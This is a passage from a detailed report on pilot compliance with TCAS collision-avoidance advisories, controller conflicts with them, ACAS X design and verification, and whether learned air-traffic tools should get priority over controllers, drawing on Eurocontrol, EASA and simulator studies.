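Eurocontrol has used radar recordings to measure pilots' compliance with RAs. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used 12 months of data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,084 encounters with at least one RA, about one for every 8,000 flight hours. After removing unusable messages and RAs shorter than eight seconds, they had 1,176 first RAs left.

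They judged the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the speed that the RA calls for. Method B also allows for a five-second reaction time and a normal rate of acceleration. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts and covers only commands to climb or descend, the kind that both crews received over Überlingen.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A, all types (1,032 RAs) | Method B, all types (894 RAs) | Method B, climb or descend (270 RAs) |
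|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 31% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 39% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% | 23% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 3% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% | 3% |

The 34 per cent rate of opposite responses under Method A is alarming but misleading, because the method can count a correct response as an opposite one. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells its pilot to level off. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and then slows the climb at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute when the eight seconds are up. "Level off" commands account for 315 of the 348 opposite responses under Method A, and for none of the nine under Method B. In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, IATA asks airlines to use Method B when they check their own flight data.

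Even with an allowance for reaction time, pilots correctly followed fewer than a third of climb and descend commands. Airbus gives a similar figure, 33.7 per cent, in its account of the Eurocontrol data. More time did not seem to help. Under Method A, pilots followed only 21 per cent of the climb commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, but that sample may be biased because a good response can end an RA early, leaving the poorer responses in the sample.

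Pilots' responses also affected how close the aircraft came. Among the closest encounters with a descend command, the average vertical distance was 393 feet when the crew followed the command and 250 feet when they did not respond. In the one encounter where the crew did the opposite, it was 69 feet. The averages are rough because this group has only 18 encounters, including three weak responses, but the order is what one would expect.

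None of this shows how often pilots obey a controller instead of TCAS, because Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots did not comply, and the radar data do not record what controllers said. In 84 per cent of the encounters only one aircraft received an RA, so no second crew was relying on a complementary manoeuvre.

Eurocontrol and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. The pilots reported manoeuvring in the opposite direction to 6 per cent of RAs and not following 15 per cent, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Seeing the other aircraft is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the radar study also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see another aircraft in time. The survey also found gaps in training. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, training covers commands to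 cross the other aircraft's altitude only about 30 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of the pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an RA had received no TCAS training in the previous five years.

Michalski and Drozdowski mention another habit that is closer to the problem over Überlingen. Many in the industry believe that pilots who receive a "level off" command often wait to level off until they reach a standard air traffic control flight level. If so, the controller's way of organising traffic still influences how pilots carry out an RA, even when no controller has contradicted it.

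We can't tell whether compliance has improved since the rule changed. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier Eurocontrol study in which about 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action after a warning, and 36 per cent after a follow-up warning. The difference between these figures and the later ones could easily come from how compliance was defined. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) shows how much the definition matters. In its experiment, pilots complied on average for 96.6 per cent of the time a resolution advisory lasted, but they complied fully in only 68 per cent of the runs.

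Unnecessary alerts may partly explain the weak responses. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that TCAS produces many of them in dense airspace near airports, and warn that they can reduce pilots' trust. They also report that, despite the poor compliance, jet airliners now have roughly one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, and that modelling suggests TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about eight even if only one of the two aircraft has it. If one crew ignores an RA, the other crew still has some protection, but may lose it if the first crew manoeuvres in the opposite direction to its RA.

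### Changes to TCAS and the autopilot

Engineers have also changed TCAS so that it depends less on perfect responses. One problem was the command "Adjust vertical speed", which meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly but did not say so. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes an Airbus A319 climbing to 26,000 feet whose pilot reacted to this command by climbing much faster.

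TCAS II version 7.1 uses "level off" instead, which specifies the manoeuvre. In the Eurocontrol data, pilots followed between 62 and 69 per cent of these commands correctly under Method B, about twice the rate for climb and descend commands. The clearer wording may have helped, but the command is also easier to follow. TCAS typically issues it when an aircraft is quickly approaching its cleared level and another aircraft is at the next level, so the crew was about to level off anyway.

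Version 7.1 also revised the logic for reversals, partly because of Überlingen, as Smith and colleagues note. The revision is meant for similar encounters, in which the aircraft stay too close in height to meet version 7's conditions for a reversal. If one crew disobeys its instruction, TCAS can now reverse the other crew's instruction sooner, for example from climb to descend.

A reversal is a useful defence against the conflict, but it comes late and requires a second quick response. Michalski and Drozdowski recorded only five reversals as the second command in an encounter. By Method A, pilots responded correctly to two, too strongly to one, too weakly to one and in the wrong direction to one. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a crew can mishandle a reversal too.

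Another remedy is to let the autopilot fly the RA. 50SkyShades reports that Airbus fitted this function to the A380 and A350, partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automatic responses increased the number of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance for crossing climbs, in which an aircraft must climb through the other's height. Training was effective without this drawback, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

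An automatic response probably also makes it harder for the pilot to follow a controller's conflicting instruction, since the pilot would have to take over from the autopilot. But it gives the controller no more information. The aircraft leaves its cleared altitude sooner, and until someone tells the controller why, an instruction to return to that altitude will still seem reasonable.

### Controllers who did not know about an RA

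The conflict occurred again in Swiss airspace on 10 June 2011, between a Germanwings Airbus A319 descending towards Stuttgart and a Hahn Air Raytheon 390, a small business jet climbing out of Zurich. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* traces it to a slip by a controller in Geneva, who cleared the Airbus to 25,000 feet by radio but entered 28,000 feet in the computer. None of the five controllers involved noticed the difference. By the time they saw that the aircraft were on conflicting paths, one crew was talking to a controller in Zurich and the other to a controller in Geneva.

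| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:36:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Airbus crew to stop their descent at 27,000 feet |
| 08:36:57 | TCAS commands the Airbus crew to keep descending, through the Raytheon's height |
| 08:36:59 | TCAS commands the Raytheon crew to climb, and the conflict alert is triggered in Geneva |
| 08:37:08 | The Geneva controller tells the Raytheon crew to descend immediately |
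| 08:37:13 | The Raytheon starts to descend |
| 08:37:25 | The Geneva controller tells the Raytheon crew to follow TCAS |
| 08:37:31 | The Raytheon is 100 feet below the Airbus, and TCAS then reverses the directions |
| 08:37:35 | The aircraft are closest, about 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally |

Estimates of the vertical distance between the aircraft at their closest point range from 50 to 236 feet, depending on the recording. The horizontal distance kept them apart, but the Board still classed the incident as having a high risk of collision.

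Like the Tupolev's crew, the Airbus crew received an instruction from a controller and then, eight seconds later, a TCAS command that contradicted it. They had begun to level off, but they dropped the controller's instruction and followed the TCAS command. When the Zurich controller then told them to turn left, they could also do that, because TCAS commands cover only vertical movement.

The Raytheon crew received the RA first and began to follow it. When the controller contradicted it, they abandoned it and descended for 18 seconds against an active command to climb. The BFU had assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The Raytheon crew's decision shows that a crew may follow the controller even when the RA comes first, though it doesn't disprove the BFU's assumption about the Tupolev's crew.

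The crew had both rules and experience to draw on. SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011* notes that both pilots held management posts at the airline and that their decision went against company procedures. Their training had also covered Überlingen, according to a summary of the investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted in a pilots' forum thread, *Final report of near-miss (Bern) June 2011*. But the Board concluded that they were not familiar enough with handling TCAS and could not apply what they knew.

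The controller's instruction was reasonable on the information he had. When the conflict alert came, the Raytheon was at 26,182 feet and the Airbus at 26,906 feet, so sending the lower aircraft down looks like the obvious solution. TCAS had issued the opposite instructions, for a crossing manoeuvre that relied on the Raytheon continuing to climb and the Airbus continuing to descend. The controller did not know which frequency the Airbus was using and had no time to consult the other sectors. The Raytheon crew could not report their RA immediately because the frequency was too busy, a problem similar to the one the Boeing's crew had over Überlingen.

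The controller eventually worked out from the aircraft's paths that TCAS was probably active and gave the instruction that the rule calls for, but by then 17 seconds had passed since he ordered the descent. The crew replied that they would follow TCAS, though they were still descending when the command reversed. Climbing again then could have taken them back towards the Airbus. Returning to the RA late is not necessarily safe, so the crew's first response matters more than a later correction.

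Squawk7777's thread also reprints a FlightGlobal article on the US National Transportation Safety Board's factual findings about a more complicated case off New York on 21 January 2011. An American Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing towards two descending military C-17s, and two controllers, each on their own frequency, were trying to separate the aircraft. One stopped the C-17s' descent at 22,000 feet. The other misunderstood a message about that height and told the 777's crew to stop climbing at 22,000 feet as well. The crew received three RAs, two to descend and then one to climb. The lead C-17 passed the 777 at the same height, 2,300 feet away horizontally.

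It is unclear from the article whether the controller instructed the 777 before or after its first RA, so this is weaker evidence of a controller contradicting an RA. But it does show a limit of the rule giving TCAS priority. The C-17s had their TCAS set to give traffic advisories only, as Air Force rules for formation flights required, so their crews had no RA to follow and the 777 had to do all the avoiding. Michalski and Drozdowski found that a small number of aircraft flew in Europe every day in this mode or with TCAS out of service.

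Crews can disregard an RA even when no controller has given a conflicting instruction. In a June 2016 encounter over Bulgaria, listed in SKYbrary's *Accident and Serious Incident Reports*, the crew of an Airbus A320 left their clearance in response to a traffic advisory alone, without telling the controller. They then ignored their RA, and the other crew restored separation by following theirs.

TCAS commands can also correct a serious controller error. Near Mulhouse in June 2010, a trainee controller's mistake put two Airbus A319s in conflict. AeroInside's *Air France A319 and Easyjet Switzerland A319 near Mulhouse* reports that they were at the same height about 15 seconds before a possible collision. When they came closest horizontally, 23 seconds after the first RAs, they were 1,760 feet apart vertically.

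### Showing the RA to the controller

In each case where a controller contradicted TCAS, the controller did not know about the RA. The BFU therefore recommended in 2004 that ICAO develop RA downlink, the automatic transmission of RAs to air traffic control. Most of the technology is already in place. When a ground radar interrogates an aircraft that has an active RA, the aircraft's transponder can reply with details of the command and of the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski based their whole study on these messages.

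An RA message received on the ground helps the controller only if it appears on the screen. In the 2011 Swiss incident, the Raytheon's transponder was already reporting the command to climb at 08:36:59, nine seconds before the controller told the crew to descend, but the controllers could not see it. In the data that Michalski and Drozdowski used, an RA could be up to four seconds old when it appeared, because the ground system processed radar data only every four seconds. Even with a four-second delay, a display would have given the controller about five seconds to notice the RA and hold back his instruction.

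In the Überlingen case, the controller would have had less time. He began his first instruction before the RA, so displaying the RA to him could not have prevented it. He began the second seven seconds after the RA. Zurich's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, so the update at 21:35:24 implies an earlier one at 21:35:00. If the RA message had appeared with that earlier update, he would have had three seconds to take it in before he repeated his order to descend.

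Some people in air traffic management feared that showing RAs on controllers' screens would do harm. FlightGlobal reported that a workshop held by Eurocontrol and Skyguide after the BFU's report raised concerns about the controller's conflict alert and the pilots' RA coming almost together. The alert prompts the controller to speak just as the pilots are responding to TCAS. Displaying the RA as well adds information when the controller is busiest and could overload them. Martin Griffin of Eurocontrol said that the ideal long-term solution would be to make the two systems work as one, but that nobody yet understood all the issues.

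The Swiss incident matches the workshop's concern closely, since the alert in Geneva and the RA on the Raytheon came in the same second. It also weakens the argument about overload, because the controller's workload came largely from trying to solve a conflict that he should by then have left to TCAS. A clear sign that an RA was active would have given him one more thing to read, but it could also have relieved him of a decision. Whether it would do so depends on how the display looks and on whether controllers have practised with it.

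A display would also require a rule about when the controller must stop changing the aircraft's flight path. Traditionally, the controller must stop when the pilot reports the RA. If the rule still depended on that report, most of the benefit of showing the RA earlier would be lost. Making the displayed message binding would require confidence that it is accurate, and Michalski and Drozdowski had to filter out some corrupted or inconsistent messages. They could do this afterwards, but a controller would have to rely on software to do it within seconds.

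RA downlink also shows the controller only what TCAS has commanded, not whether the crew are obeying. Controllers who assumed that every crew with a "climb" on the screen was climbing would often be wrong, because in the Eurocontrol data pilots had not responded to nearly a quarter of climb and descend commands after eight seconds. The controller's process model needs both the command and the aircraft's actual movement, and the movement takes longer to show on radar. Until it does, the safest thing a controller can do is say nothing about height to either crew, but the present rule requires this only once the controller knows there is an RA.

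## Does the case for TCAS priority hold for a learned advisory?

Regulators gave resolution advisories (RAs) priority over controllers' instructions when engineers still wrote the logic of TCAS by hand, as if-then rules. Its designated successor, ACAS X, chooses RAs using a table of scores that a computer has optimised. Developers are also applying machine learning to tools that support controllers on the ground. Whether advice from these newer systems deserves the same priority depends on why pilots should obey RAs.

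### The reasons for obeying an RA

The BFU compared TCAS with stall warnings and ground proximity warnings, which interrupt a chain of errors just before it ends in an accident. TCAS computes the manoeuvre but a pilot must fly it, and the BFU argued that this arrangement makes sense only if crews worldwide comply. It concluded that "only one procedure can be permitted", in which the crew follow the RA without delay and report the manoeuvre to the controller.

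In simulations, collision risk falls eightfold when one aircraft has TCAS. If both have it and both crews respond, the risk falls by a factor of about 62, according to Katz and colleagues, so the second crew's equipment and response reduce it by nearly another factor of eight.

The BFU's argument, together with the way engineers build and approve these systems, gives five reasons for obeying an RA:

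- The crew have too little time to consult the controller or check another instrument.
- The crew, though in principle entitled to the final decision, have no better information than the RA.
- The other crew receive a matching command if their aircraft has TCAS.
- The system has one narrow task, which is to prevent a collision within the next minute or so.
- Engineers tested the logic thoroughly before crews had to rely on it.

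The BFU also assumed that TCAS issues an RA only when other defences, such as the controller's instructions, are inadequate or wrong. The many unnecessary alerts near airports show that this is not always true. The rule of obeying RAs can still be justified, because an unneeded manoeuvre usually has minor consequences and a pilot can't reliably tell in time which alerts are unneeded. But the justification then depends on the results over many encounters, not on every RA being right.

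### How ACAS X computes its commands

Changing one TCAS rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. This made it difficult to reduce unnecessary alerts safely, and at the start of the 2010s the FAA began to support the development of ACAS X. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the situation changes partly by chance and partly through the actions of a decision-maker.

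For commands to climb or descend, the model uses five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. It assigns probabilities to what could happen next, such as the other aircraft accelerating up or down at random, or the pilot responding slowly.

The designers also assign costs. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, has a very high cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA has a much lower one, which discourages unnecessary commands. The computer then works backwards from the point where no time remains. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it calculates an expected total cost:

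C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost and P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The last term is the cost of the best action in that situation, which the computer has already calculated because it works backward from the end.

Some invented numbers show how this balances safety against unnecessary alerts. Suppose a near collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 10.

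| Chance of a near collision | Expected cost of no advisory | Expected cost of "climb" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% without an advisory, 0.1% with one | 50 | 10 + 10 = 20 | "Climb" |
| 0.05% without an advisory, 0.01% with one | 5 | 1 + 10 = 11 | No advisory |

The advisory reduces the risk by the same proportion in both cases, but the risk in the second is too small to justify an advisory. This result depends on the costs, which the designers had to tune carefully.

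In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation and selects the action with the best expected score. Because its sensors are imprecise, it averages each action's scores across several possible situations, weighted by how likely each situation is. TCAS uses a single estimate, so over Überlingen its choice of directions depended on an uncertain difference of about 50 feet.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified table with only three options: climb, descend and no advisory. When two aircraft are level at nearly the same height, the best choice can be to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher. The Tupolev and the Boeing were in this position. If their TCAS units had waited a few seconds longer, the Tupolev's descent would have shown in the data, and the Boeing's crew might have received a command to climb. The simplified table doesn't show whether the approved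 version of ACAS X would have waited long enough, and waiting leaves less time to manoeuvre.

ACAS X can still contradict a controller, because none of its five quantities represents the controller's instruction. Its model of the pilot treats the response delay as a series of chances to begin the manoeuvre. If that chance were one in five each second, about one pilot in nine would still not have responded after ten seconds (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The model therefore allows for slow pilots, but not for one who does the opposite because a controller said so. ACAS X can respond to that opposite manoeuvre only once it detects the aircraft's movement.

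### What a table has that a trained network lacks

An optimised table differs from a neural network trained from data. The designers of ACAS X specified the model and the penalties, and a computer calculated the best action for each point on a grid of situations. Engineers can inspect any entry, and if the advice is bad, they can look for the fault in the model, the penalties, the grid or the way the system combines entries. A neural network adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, so it can also go wrong in situations between the examples, even if every example was correct.

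Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the ACAS X table in a compressed form that takes up less memory on board. The network only approximates the table, so someone has to check whether the compression has introduced errors. This became one of the first applications of neural network verification, which proves mathematically what a network will do over a whole range of inputs. For example, it can check whether the network always recommends an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Such proofs cover only the properties that someone thought to specify.

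Even the original table is too large to verify directly. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) put the number of regions in its core at 29,212,664, which gives at least half a trillion cases. They instead identify "safe regions", which are combinations of position and speed from which an aircraft can avoid a near collision. An advisory that keeps the aircraft in such a region is safe, but the proof does not show that every advisory in the table does so.

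Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft would fly in a straight line, so they would not have covered the Tupolev's descent. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently and may unintentionally interfere with each other. They prove that, under certain conditions, one pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the other does. One condition is a limit on the other aircraft's vertical acceleration. The proof doesn't guarantee that a real pilot will fly the manoeuvre, and compliance with RAs is often poor.

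Testing covers some of what the proofs leave out. Developers run ACAS X through many simulated encounters, using statistical models of how aircraft behave near each other, based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. They spent 15 months alternating between evaluation and tuning, and flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners. Pilots then flew ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months of ordinary operations, which revealed further problems with the traffic advisories and the tracking of other aircraft.

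The FAA has issued technical standards for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo, a related version for special operations. Other versions are for large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and helicopters (Xr). The FAA standards allow manufacturers to seek approval for equipment, but they don't show how many airliners carry it. In 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that regulations require, and they expect it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives.

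For airliners, the case for priority applies to ACAS X almost unchanged. Crews have no more time than before, the task is the same, and the system has been tested extensively. The two aircraft also receive compatible commands, because ACAS X coordinates in the same way as TCAS, even when only one of them has the new system. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its command first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft's system must then select a compatible command.

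The case for priority is weaker for ACAS Xu, because it can also command turns. Two aircraft avoid each other vertically if one goes up and the other down, but the best pair of turns depends on the geometry and is least clear when their paths cross, as they did over Überlingen. Commands to turn also create a new way to contradict a controller. In the Swiss incident of 2011, the Airbus crew could obey both TCAS and the controller's instruction to turn left, but with a system that commands turns, a crew might not be able to obey both.

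### A learned tool that advises the controller

A tool on the ground could propose a solution several minutes before two aircraft lose separation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of machine learning in air traffic management. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance with two detailed examples for air traffic management. One predicts how fast aircraft will climb or descend, and the other supports the spacing of arriving aircraft by time. Both tasks are narrower than choosing which aircraft should move, but a tool that proposes solutions would depend on similar predictions.

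| Reason for priority | RA from TCAS or ACAS Xa | Learned proposal minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | About 35 seconds at cruising height | Usually enough time to compare alternatives |
| No better information | The crew have a display and perhaps a view of the other aircraft's lights | The controller may know about requests, weather or plans that the tool's data lack |
| Matching command | Sent automatically to the other aircraft | Neither crew hears anything until the controller speaks |
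| Narrow task | Prevent a collision | Also limit delay, fuel use and work for neighbouring sectors |
| Tested logic | Extensive simulations and flight tests | Depends on how well the training and test data match the traffic |

The BFU's argument for a single procedure is weaker when there is more time. In the last half-minute, each crew must be able to count on the other's response. Several minutes earlier, one controller can decide for both aircraft, and it matters little whether he turns one or makes the other climb, as long as the solution works. Even if the tool proposes the best of several good solutions, that isn't a reason to forbid the others.

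Predictions are also less certain over longer periods. If an aircraft descends at 2,000 feet per minute when the tool expected 1,500, the error after two minutes is 1,000 feet, which is the entire vertical separation required over Überlingen. A controller who has just heard a pilot ask for a slower descent might predict the descent better than the tool, but only if the tool's data doesn't include the request.

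The comparison favours the tool more when the controller has not noticed the conflict. The BFU points out that people who divide their attention tend to see what they expect and may miss the unexpected. In Zurich, a working visual alert could have shown the controller the conflict well before he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. A well-tested tool could therefore deserve a high degree of trust when it warns of a conflict, even if its solution does not deserve priority. A rule could require the controller to check every warning but let him choose the manoeuvre.

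A learned tool is harder to test than a collision-avoidance system because it must deal with more aircraft, more possible instructions and local ways of working. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that the performance of learned systems depends heavily on their training and operational data, and that they may be sensitive to changes in how people use them. A tool that performs well in one sector could therefore do worse after a change in routes, even if its software stays the same.

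### Authority in the European guidance

*EASA Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (second issue, March 2024) sets out levels of human authority and defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

| Level | Division of work | What the human can do in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | The system provides information or advice, and the human makes and carries out every decision | Reject the advice |
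| 2A | The system carries out tasks under the human's direction | Check every decision and intervene in every action |
| 2B | The system makes some decisions itself, and both can adjust the division of tasks | Intervene in every action |
| 3A | The system decides and acts while the human oversees it | Override selected decisions when an alert shows that safety or security requires it |
| 3B | The system decides and acts with no human involved | Nothing |

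A tool that only proposes solutions to a controller would be at Level 1. If it sent instructions to aircraft itself, it would be at Level 2 or 3. At Levels 1 and 2 the human prevails in a disagreement and stays accountable for the operation. EASA also wants the system to explain its results in enough detail and at the right time. A controller with several minutes can use an explanation to find out why the tool disagrees, but a pilot responding to an RA has no time for one.

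Under EASA's rules for dividing work, either the human or the system may have a particular task at any moment, but not both. The controller and TCAS broke this principle at Überlingen, since both were instructing the Tupolev's crew to change height to avoid the same aircraft. The rules would require designers to decide in advance who has that task or, at Level 2B, to provide a way for the human and the system to reassign it as they work.

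A compulsory RA doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, as at Level 1, but by law may not reject the advice except in a few emergencies. The levels are based on the assumption that a human who carries out every action also makes the decisions. The guidance need not cover TCAS, which does not use machine learning, but a learned advisory with the same priority would be just as hard to classify. Calling it "assistance" because a human operates the controls would understate its authority.

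The guidance also limits how much can depend on a learned component. EASA initially excludes supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, from the most safety-critical uses, including the top two assurance levels for aircraft equipment. It accepts unsupervised learning, which has no labels, only for much less critical uses. The guidance's second issue also requires developers to stop a system's learning before approval, so that authorities know exactly what they are approving. A learned collision-avoidance system that crews had to obey would probably be too critical to qualify.

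Most of this is not yet binding, although EASA already applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The draft third issue of the concept paper, published in June (EASA, 2026), adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Katz and colleagues warn that collision-avoidance systems trained with deep reinforcement learning are often brittle.

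### Should the machine or the responsible human decide?

Supporters of machine priority can cite the Tupolev's crew, who had full authority and used it to abandon the one manoeuvre that TCAS had coordinated with the Boeing. Allowing humans to override a machine helps only if they can recognise when it is wrong. In the last seconds they often can't, and each exception makes it harder for the other crew to know what to expect. On this view, a machine should have priority if it gives better results than people do under the same conditions, even if engineers didn't write its rules by hand. A learned system could therefore earn priority by passing tests as demanding as those for TCAS.

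The opposing view is that people who answer for an outcome must have the power to prevent it. Pilots and controllers may face an investigation or a trial after following bad advice, and they can't defend a decision they could not understand. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, views "black box" systems that people cannot understand or track as unsuitable. Human authority may also help in practice, because tests can only cover situations that their designers or search methods produced, and a human may notice when the actual situation is different.

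This second argument is strong for a tool that advises controllers minutes ahead, because the controller has time to notice a problem and act on it. It is much weaker for an RA. EASA itself says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations. Leaving a pilot formally in charge of a decision that nobody can make well in a few seconds means that someone can be blamed, but it does little for safety.

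Aviation has partly resolved the conflict over RAs by moving responsibility along with authority. Once an aircraft leaves its cleared height to follow an RA, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other traffic. The pilot is responsible for following the command, while whether the command is to climb or descend depends on a design that engineers tested and regulators approved. If regulators ever give a learned ground tool priority, they would need to relieve the controller of responsibility in a similar way. Otherwise the controller would have to follow the tool's advice and still answer for the result.

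## What do controllers do when a learned advisory contradicts their own plan?

Controllers' current tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but don't suggest how to resolve them, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore have to use simulators to study how controllers respond to a machine's proposals.

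Much of this research concerns "strategic conformance", meaning how closely a machine's way of solving a problem matches the person's. *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2015) and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) apply the term to air traffic control. Several earlier attempts to introduce automated conflict resolution there had failed because controllers would not accept it. A safe tool can go unused if controllers reject workable advice because they would have done something else.

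### Controllers judging their own solutions

A project called MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers imitated one. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. Two weeks later they handled the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its proposals repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently, for example by turning the other aircraft.

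The team rotated the airspace and renamed the exit points so that the controllers would not recognise the scenarios. The controllers reported afterwards that they had not noticed the replays. Each scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, and all the traffic stayed at one height, so the controllers could change only heading and speed. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject a proposal, and if they rejected it they could solve the conflict their own way.

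| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of proposals in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the proposals fully. If so, some of the extra acceptance came from less checking, and a tool could appear most successful in heavy traffic, when controllers were least able to catch its mistakes.

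The controllers rated how difficult each scenario was, but the team did not measure workload directly. The ratings rose with traffic and did not depend on whose solution the controllers had received. It also made no difference whether an unanswered proposal lapsed or took effect automatically, because the controllers nearly always answered in time.

The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, and the team told the controllers that every proposal would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. The experiment could therefore measure how often controllers reject workable advice, but not how often they accept bad advice.

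### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

By Westin's count, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 proposals that were based on their own solutions. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61. Either way, they rejected about a quarter. Controllers may be prejudiced against machines, or they may not always solve the same conflict in the same way.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations, and the effect of the display, with 14 Swedish controllers. Each controller solved the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Seven always sent the first aircraft they moved behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. Individual controllers were less consistent about details such as which aircraft to move and whether to turn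 it left or right.

The controllers' own accounts were no more reliable. Seven controllers consistently solved the conflict by sending aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve it, none chose that solution, and four said they would send B behind A. Designers of a tool meant to match a controller's plan would have to choose whether to base it on the controller's actions or stated preferences.

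Westin and colleagues also mention that some of MUFASA's replays were averages of several solutions rather than exact copies. Some of the rejected proposals may therefore have resembled the controller's own solutions less closely than their label implied. Together with the variation between attempts, this could explain the rejections even if controllers had no prejudice against automation.

The test for prejudice itself was inconclusive. Researchers gave five experienced controllers proposals attributed either to another controller or to automation. The controllers accepted 19 out of 20, so there was no difference in behaviour to explain, and some said they had accepted proposals they disagreed with. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own.

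In the test of the display, nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their usual solution and 12 of 18 that did not. This difference was far from statistically significant, and response times did not differ significantly either. The Irish result is therefore the main evidence that matching advice raises acceptance, as the later trials were too small to confirm or rule out the effect.

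### Models based on individual controllers

No algorithm produced the advice in MUFASA, but its successor, MAHALO, used machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They analysed data from 32, who averaged 21 years of experience in Italy and about 16 in Sweden, much more than the Irish group.

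Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading when two aircraft were in conflict. The proposals came from three kinds of model:

- A personal model reflected how that controller had solved the conflict before.
- A group model learned from the recorded solutions of many controllers.
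- An optimised model ignored the controllers' habits and learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little extra distance flown.

Only the group and optimised models were learned. The researchers also tried to train personal models, but each controller had supplied too little data, so they built each personal model from patterns in that controller's solutions. An earlier study with twelve novices had trained a separate model for each person, and these models predicted people's choices better than a shared model did, particularly for people who were consistent.

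The researchers also varied the explanation. Controllers saw either a line showing the proposed heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the line and diagram with text giving the model's target distance. They could accept a proposal, change the heading by a few degrees, or change it more substantially. Only the Swedish controllers could reject a proposal outright. Westin and colleagues describe the typical responses in each condition but do not give overall acceptance percentages or average times.

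| Trial and conflict | Response to the proposals | Workload and response time |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, aircraft crossing at 68° | Usually accepted the optimised proposals as given, and nudged the others | No significant difference |
| Italy, aircraft crossing at 134° | No significant difference in acceptance | Workload rose as proposals matched less well |
| Sweden, 68° | Usually accepted the personal proposals, often nudged the optimised ones, and nudged or changed the group ones | Faster with personal than with group proposals |
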